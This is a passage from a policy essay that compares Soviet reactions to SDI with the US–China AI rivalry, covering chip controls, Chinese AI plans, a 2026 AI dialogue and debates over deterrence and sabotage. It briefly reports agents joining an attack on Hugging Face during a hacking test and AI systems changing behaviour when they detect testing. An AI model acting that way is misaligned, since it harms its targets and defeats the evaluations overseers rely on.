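That August, the Financial Times reported a second reason. On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the United States would not sell China its best chips, or even its third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the newspaper's sources, senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators began discouraging companies from buying the H20.

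If the report is right, Lutnick's remark helped reduce sales that his own government had just permitted, even though it committed him to nothing. The remark was believable because it was bad for business. A seller has good reason to call his product safe and fairly priced, but none to tell customers that he is trying to make them dependent. Reagan's assurance that he did not seek superiority was harder to believe because he had reason to give it whether or not it was true.

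But Chinese regulators also had domestic reasons to discourage imports. Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese designers of AI chips, gained customers when Nvidia lost them. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centers had to use Chinese chips. These orders went well beyond what was needed to answer an insult. After Trump offered the H200, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers were blocking it, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch for several companies. That looks like an attempt to ration American chips so that Chinese chipmakers would still have buyers.

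The table puts the same questions to the main Chinese measures.

| Measure | Did it begin before November 2024? | American act that officials pointed to | Domestic purpose | Money or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State chip funds, 2014–24 | Yes | None by name | Replace imported chips | About 690 billion yuan in three funds |
| AI fund, January 2025 | Unclear | None by name | Support AI companies | 60 billion yuan |
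| Governance proposals, July 2025 | Partly, in a 2023 initiative | None by name | Diplomatic influence | None yet |
| Limits on American chips, from July 2025 | A ban on some uses of Micron's memory chips in 2023 was similar | Proposals to track exported chips | Customers for Chinese chipmakers | Lost sales for Nvidia |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Yes | None by name | Productivity and public services | Targets for using AI |
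| Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Narrower controls did | The rule on half-owned companies | Bargaining power | Export licenses, later suspended |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | It followed a regular schedule | None by name | Growth and self-reliance | Priorities for investment |

### Public replies and the September 2026 dialogue

In public, Chinese leaders objected more often to American policy than to particular declarations. In March 2023, five months after the chip controls, Xi told a meeting of business representatives that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He rarely named the United States so directly. In January 2025, two months after the commission's report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos, without mentioning the commission, that disorderly competition in AI could become a "gray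 rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government issued a 13-point plan for governing AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The timing made it easy for journalists to contrast American dominance with Chinese cooperation, and Li may have sharpened his speech for that purpose. But Shanghai holds the conference every year, and the proposals built on an initiative that Xi had announced in October 2023. In that text, published the day after the second round of chip controls, the Chinese government opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", so its complaint about American conduct was older than the Action Plan. The proposals required little of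 China, and Beijing had reason to make them even without the Action Plan, since many developing countries wanted more say over AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported new exchanges as part of trade consultations a few days before Xi visited Washington in September 2026.

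At that summit, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In contrast to Trump, Xi said the technology must develop under human control, as reported in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

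The agreement had few details. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it covered, or what information each government would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also spoke of the need to combine competition with responsible leadership. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi again.

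Neither government gave anything up by agreeing to the dialogue, and four days after the White House announced it, Trump was predicting a winner and a loser. The channel could still become informative if a government used it to report an embarrassing failure in one of its own systems, because doing so would mean giving something up.

### Is Beijing racing toward AGI?

The American commission assumed that China was a rival in a race to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing for AGI or superintelligence as a decisive advantage. In August 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI while China concentrated on applying existing AI.

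Chinese policy documents give this view considerable support. The numerical targets in AI Plus measure how widely people use AI, not how capable the best model is. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That July he questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that he was not seeking as much computing power as possible, as soon as possible.

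Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest in AGI. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, proposed that China give AGI the same priority it had once given to its nuclear and satellite programs. This was twenty months before the American commission made its similar proposal, and both came from people whose fields would benefit. The Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" that April, although the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to superintelligence. Like American companies, Chinese ones can have such ambitions without orders from the state.

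*Wuhan's AI Development*, a 2025 report by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions the contrast between applications and AGI. It describes a citywide effort to put AI into factories, commerce and government, and argues that systems learning from real-world data could offer a different route to AGI. If Chinese leaders agree, AI Plus could be a way to pursue both applications and AGI. But a plan to make factories more productive would look much the same whether or not its sponsors expected it to lead to AGI.

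The chip shortage makes China's intentions harder to infer. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. A government that wanted to race but lacked chips might also emphasize applications, because they need less computing power than training the largest models.

China's treatment of Nvidia is a partial test of whether it is racing to AGI, since a government in that race should have bought every good chip it was allowed to. Chinese regulators instead discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed the H200. According to the Financial Times, officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and the company lost months before returning to Nvidia's. These decisions suggest that Beijing was willing to slow down its best companies to build a domestic chip industry.

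The test is not conclusive. Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centers or buy smuggled ones, so the limits may have hurt them less than they seemed to. Beijing might also have been preparing for a longer race, in which it could not depend on a supplier that Washington had already cut off several times. That would still be a different strategy from the sprint the commission described, with control over the supply of chips mattering more than a year's delay.

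### What the public record leaves open

No equivalent of the Kataev papers exists for Chinese AI policy. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, oversees science and technology policy but publishes little about its meetings. Outsiders don't know who asked for the third chip fund, how much of its 344 billion yuan they requested before October 2022, or whether the Politburo ever discussed the American call for an AGI program.

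Published documents can still reveal priorities. Lambeth and Lewis correctly judged Moscow's priorities in 1983 from newspapers and broadcasts alone, while American officials were much less accurate in estimating secret Soviet laser weapons. By analogy, the emphasis on applications and chips in Chinese plans is probably genuine, but the lack of a published AGI program is only weak evidence that no secret one exists.

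Even when Chinese authorities explain a measure, the explanation is a poor guide to their motives. In May 2023 they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, citing network security. The decision could also have been retaliation for the chip controls or a favor to Chinese memory makers, and the announcement would have been the same in each case. To identify the motive, a historian would need the drafts, and in particular would need to know whether the ministry responsible for industry had asked for the ban before the security regulator found a reason for it.

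## How far the missile-defense case carries over to AI

Chinese archives are still closed, and Soviet ones are an imperfect substitute because SDI was a weapons program with one customer, while AI is a commercial technology that armed forces also want. The table lists the differences most likely to affect how a rival reacts.

| Feature | SDI | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Congress, which cut every request | Mostly private companies |
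| Gap between claim and capability | Lasers at least 100 times too weak | Narrow for many computer tasks, unknown for decisive military superiority |
| What a rival can see | Budgets, flight tests, launches | Data centers and released models, but not unreleased ones |
| Civilian value | Little | The main reason for the spending |
| Cheap counter | Decoys, faster rockets, attacks on satellites | Copying and theft for most uses; disputed for superintelligence |
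| Treaty limits | The 1972 ABM Treaty | None on building advanced AI |

### Money, performance and visibility

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). SDI received $30.4 billion up to 1993. Prices have risen two- to threefold since the late 1980s, so the four companies planned to spend at least eight times as much in one year as SDI received in total, though not all of it goes to AI.

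Companies are spending heavily on AI data centers, but this mainly shows what they expect to earn from customers. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn less about American policy from a new Microsoft data center than a Soviet analyst could from Congress's funding of interceptors.

Talk of a race can also attract money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that fear of losing an AGI race to China helps justify aggressive investment. Its example is Stargate, a data-center project that Trump endorsed. The project's backers announced that they hoped to spend $500 billion on it.

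AI's measured performance has improved faster than anything in SDI did. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set by September 2026. The effect on finished work is smaller. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

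Some of this capability is already dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

An AI system that can break into a company is still far from one that can find every missile submarine in the ocean. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers superintelligence a threat to human survival but calls it "only a theoretical possibility" for now. The gap between claims of decisive military superiority and actual capability may therefore be as wide for AI as it was for SDI. It is also harder to measure. Physicists could calculate how much more power a laser needed to destroy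 a missile, but nobody has a similar formula for how capable an AI system must be to win a war.

A rival can see much of AI from outside, because large data centers show up on satellite photographs and it can try any released model it has access to. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that governments could also track published evaluations, computing power and energy use. But she acknowledges that much of the important progress is in code and data, which outsiders can't count as they count missiles.

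Even AI developers may misjudge what their systems can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior, which was not a concern with missile interceptors.

AI's civilian uses make a treaty difficult too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems look so similar that inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data to tell them apart, and few governments or companies would show these to a rival. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, limited large radars and interceptor sites, which satellites could photograph. It also gave Moscow an agreed text to quote against Reagan and a right to advance notice of an American withdrawal, while China has neither protection against an American AI project.

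### What leaders believe

In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do and expect it to do. A government might attack a rival's data centers because it wrongly thinks the rival is about to become invincible. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell AI's military potential while it leads and its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate in order to attract investors.

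Mueller does not mention SDI, but the Reykjavik summit partly supports his argument. Gorbachev gave up deep missile cuts there because of beam weapons that his own experts thought were a long way off. Mueller's advice may be hard for a president to follow, though, since Reagan ignored similar instructions of his own.

Soviet physicists, generals and ministers disagreed about SDI, which makes it hard to treat "what leaders believe" as a single belief. The ministries behind the 1985 program would probably have wanted the work whatever they thought of American lasers. If Podvig is right about the later 1980s, Soviet leaders felt reassured because they were confident in their own countermeasures, and their opinion of SDI may have mattered less.

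Mueller's argument requires an account of what changes beliefs, because otherwise it could explain almost any outcome. He gives a partial account, expecting foreign governments to go by actions when words and actions conflict, but also to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

The first half of this rule fits the Soviet response in 1983 and 1984, when Moscow's sustained campaign against SDI followed American funding and tests. The second half helps explain why Reagan's assurances achieved so little. Applied to China, the two halves can lead to opposite conclusions. A Chinese official who judges by actions would notice that Trump agreed to sell China powerful chips, while a suspicious one would remember the talk of dominance.

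Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence of it. This disbelief would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also leave governments unprepared for an AI system that escapes human control. The Soviet case suggests such disbelief may not last, since Soviet commentators took SDI more seriously once it had funding and a successful test.

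### Decoys and coin flips

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even superintelligence would free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, despite its tiny economy, can deter the United States from invading. To remove this deterrent, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

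A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Suppose the attacker must destroy 200 launchers and has a 99 percent chance against each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

Better AI might raise the chance of destroying each launcher to 99.9 percent. The attacker would still face about an 18 percent risk that at least one of the 200 survives. Real failures would not be independent, since one faulty sensor could spoil many shots. Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could rehearse the attack, so the attacker would not know how far to trust its estimates. Congress's technology office raised a similar objection to SDI's software in 1988.

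Fearon asks what would happen if AI perfected the "Star Wars shield" that Reagan imagined with SDI. He answers that a rival could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably or bombs smuggled into the country. He also points to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop, which he thinks Russia developed partly out of worry about American defenses.

Some countermeasures would work against an AI of any intelligence. If a general chooses between attack routes by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict his choice until he gives the order. Keeping launch systems off outside networks is another simple precaution.

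Soviet engineers reached much the same conclusion about SDI. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev promised "an asymmetrical reply" and said the Soviet Union would not sacrifice much to make it (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He could hardly have said otherwise after the summit, but the Politburo ordered faster work on countermeasures the same day.

Soviet scientists were discussing cheap countermeasures years before Soviet negotiators stopped linking missile cuts to SDI. This delay gives Fearon's argument less support. He partly allows for it, since he expects that countries trying to restore their ability to retaliate could create new dangers and expenses.

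Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a capability that nobody can yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

SDI is least helpful as a guide when a rival doesn't know what invention it will face. Soviet designers knew that a laser had to heat a missile's skin, so they could spin the missile or coat it, but they could not have designed a countermeasure to an unspecified invention. Fearon has a good answer for weapons that need hardware. Even brilliant designs have to pass through factories, training and military bureaucracies, which gives the rival time to respond. His answer is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factory, and he accepts that a large lead in hacking could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for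 a while.

His argument also covers only conquest and coercion between nuclear powers. He thinks AI could help a country seize or defend smaller territories and improve Chinese or American targeting in a war over Taiwan. Beijing could therefore have good military reasons to fear falling behind even if its nuclear deterrent remained secure.

### Would a rival sabotage the research?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Such sabotage would be a more drastic reaction than anything Moscow attempted against SDI.

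Their reasoning depends on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival would be in danger whether or not the builders kept control of the AI, because they might dominate everyone else if they did, and the AI might threaten everyone if they didn't.

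The rival would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train a model. It might then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues regard large data centers as easy to damage and very expensive to protect.

The Soviet Union does not seem to have planned to damage American laboratories or prevent SDI tests by force. None of the programs that Podvig reconstructs had that purpose. Their weapons would have attacked American satellites in orbit or helped Soviet missiles get past them. Moscow tried to hold back the research itself through diplomacy and propaganda.

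This is only moderate evidence that nobody considered sabotage. Kataev worked with the defense industry and had little reason to record KGB operations. A plan to damage a laboratory would more likely have come from the KGB, so a historian would need its files on SDI to settle the question.

But Moscow might have had good reasons not to attack SDI's laboratories. An attack on an American laboratory could have started a war, and SDI's failure would have done the Soviet Union no harm. Soviet leaders could also wait, because a space-based defense would take years to deploy and they could still attack it afterward. Hendrycks and his coauthors, by contrast, assume that once a rival has superintelligence it may be too late to respond. If Fearon is right that cheap countermeasures would still exist, states would have much less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project.

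As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm meant to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. In both cases the target had no nuclear weapons. SDI is closer to the present rivalry in this respect, because the country doing the research could retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They add that either might take the risk if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

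Another objection is that sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote critics led by Iskander Rehman, who point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Suppose success is worth V, the project costs C, and rivals will wreck it with probability p. If the builder loses nothing else, it should go ahead whenever

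(1 − p)V > C.

If a project is worth ten times its cost, giving up is the better choice only when sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful. The builder would have to spend research money on protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it continued anyway, its rivals would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any country would continue if it expected a strong response. The first part of this answer supports the claim that sabotage can slow a rival, which is easier to believe than the claim that it can create a lasting stalemate.

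An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that deterrence fails altogether when the winner takes everything. In its account, each country would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first, because both share the risk of catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize. But sharing a catastrophe doesn't make it less harmful to the country that causes it. The argument therefore justifies racing only if leaders consider losing nearly as bad as catastrophe, or think their rival will cause one anyway.

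Soviet leaders never came close to believing that coming second to SDI would be fatal. In 1985 they paid for research and put off any decision to deploy, which is hard to reconcile with that belief.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw their missile-defense parallel from the ABM Treaty. They suggest that countries could agree not to fortify their data centers, just as the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defenses. Mueller sees less danger in such protection, because most of it adds little offensive power. Their disagreement resembles the debate over whether SDI was a shield or cover for a first strike. Fortifying a data center is threatening only if the work inside could give its owner a decisive weapon.

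The history of the ABM Treaty also suggests that an agreement to stay vulnerable can be hard to defend politically. Reagan challenged the treaty's logic with a simple promise to protect Americans. A company that wanted to bury a data center could make an equally appealing case, and voters might find it strange to leave a valuable building exposed to reassure China.

### Do declarations matter more for AI?

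There is a good case that McNamara's argument that states react to potential actions would apply more strongly to AI than it did to SDI, if automated research works as Hendrycks expects. A skeptical Soviet official could wait for American hardware because it would take years to build, but a Chinese official who waits for proof may have much less time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, less time than the CIA allowed for a complex Soviet weapon.

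Rivals also have to rely more on stated goals in AI than in missile defense, because the hardware is more ambiguous. An interceptor in orbit has an obvious purpose, but a data center can be used to run chatbots, design weapons or train a superintelligence.

A declaration could also start a race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is. Reagan's speech could not have had quite that effect, because Soviet work on missile defense and lasers was already well under way.

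One argument against the comparison is that AI investment depends less on presidential decisions than SDI did. SDI would not have existed in 1983 without Reagan's decision, but American companies would be building most of their data centers even if no president had ever mentioned dominance. Beijing therefore learns little from a declaration that it can't learn from the companies' spending and products. American policy has also contradicted the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

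China has easier ways to catch up than the Soviet Union had. Moscow could never have bought a version of SDI or learned much about it from a commercial product. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy or steal the technology and put it to better use. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between the leading powers to remain too short for either to exploit.

The first case is strong only if being first gives a lasting and decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the argument for racing depends on this assumption, and on two others: that AGI is feasible soon, and that someone else is racing or likely to. Without such an advantage, losing is much less frightening.

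So far the second case fits events better, since most Chinese measures have followed older plans or American chip controls. That could change if a government backed a declaration of supremacy with a large secret project of its own and put the computers where rivals could not see or reach them. No American declaration is publicly known to have come with such a project. The first funding for the Genesis Mission was less than a thousandth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.
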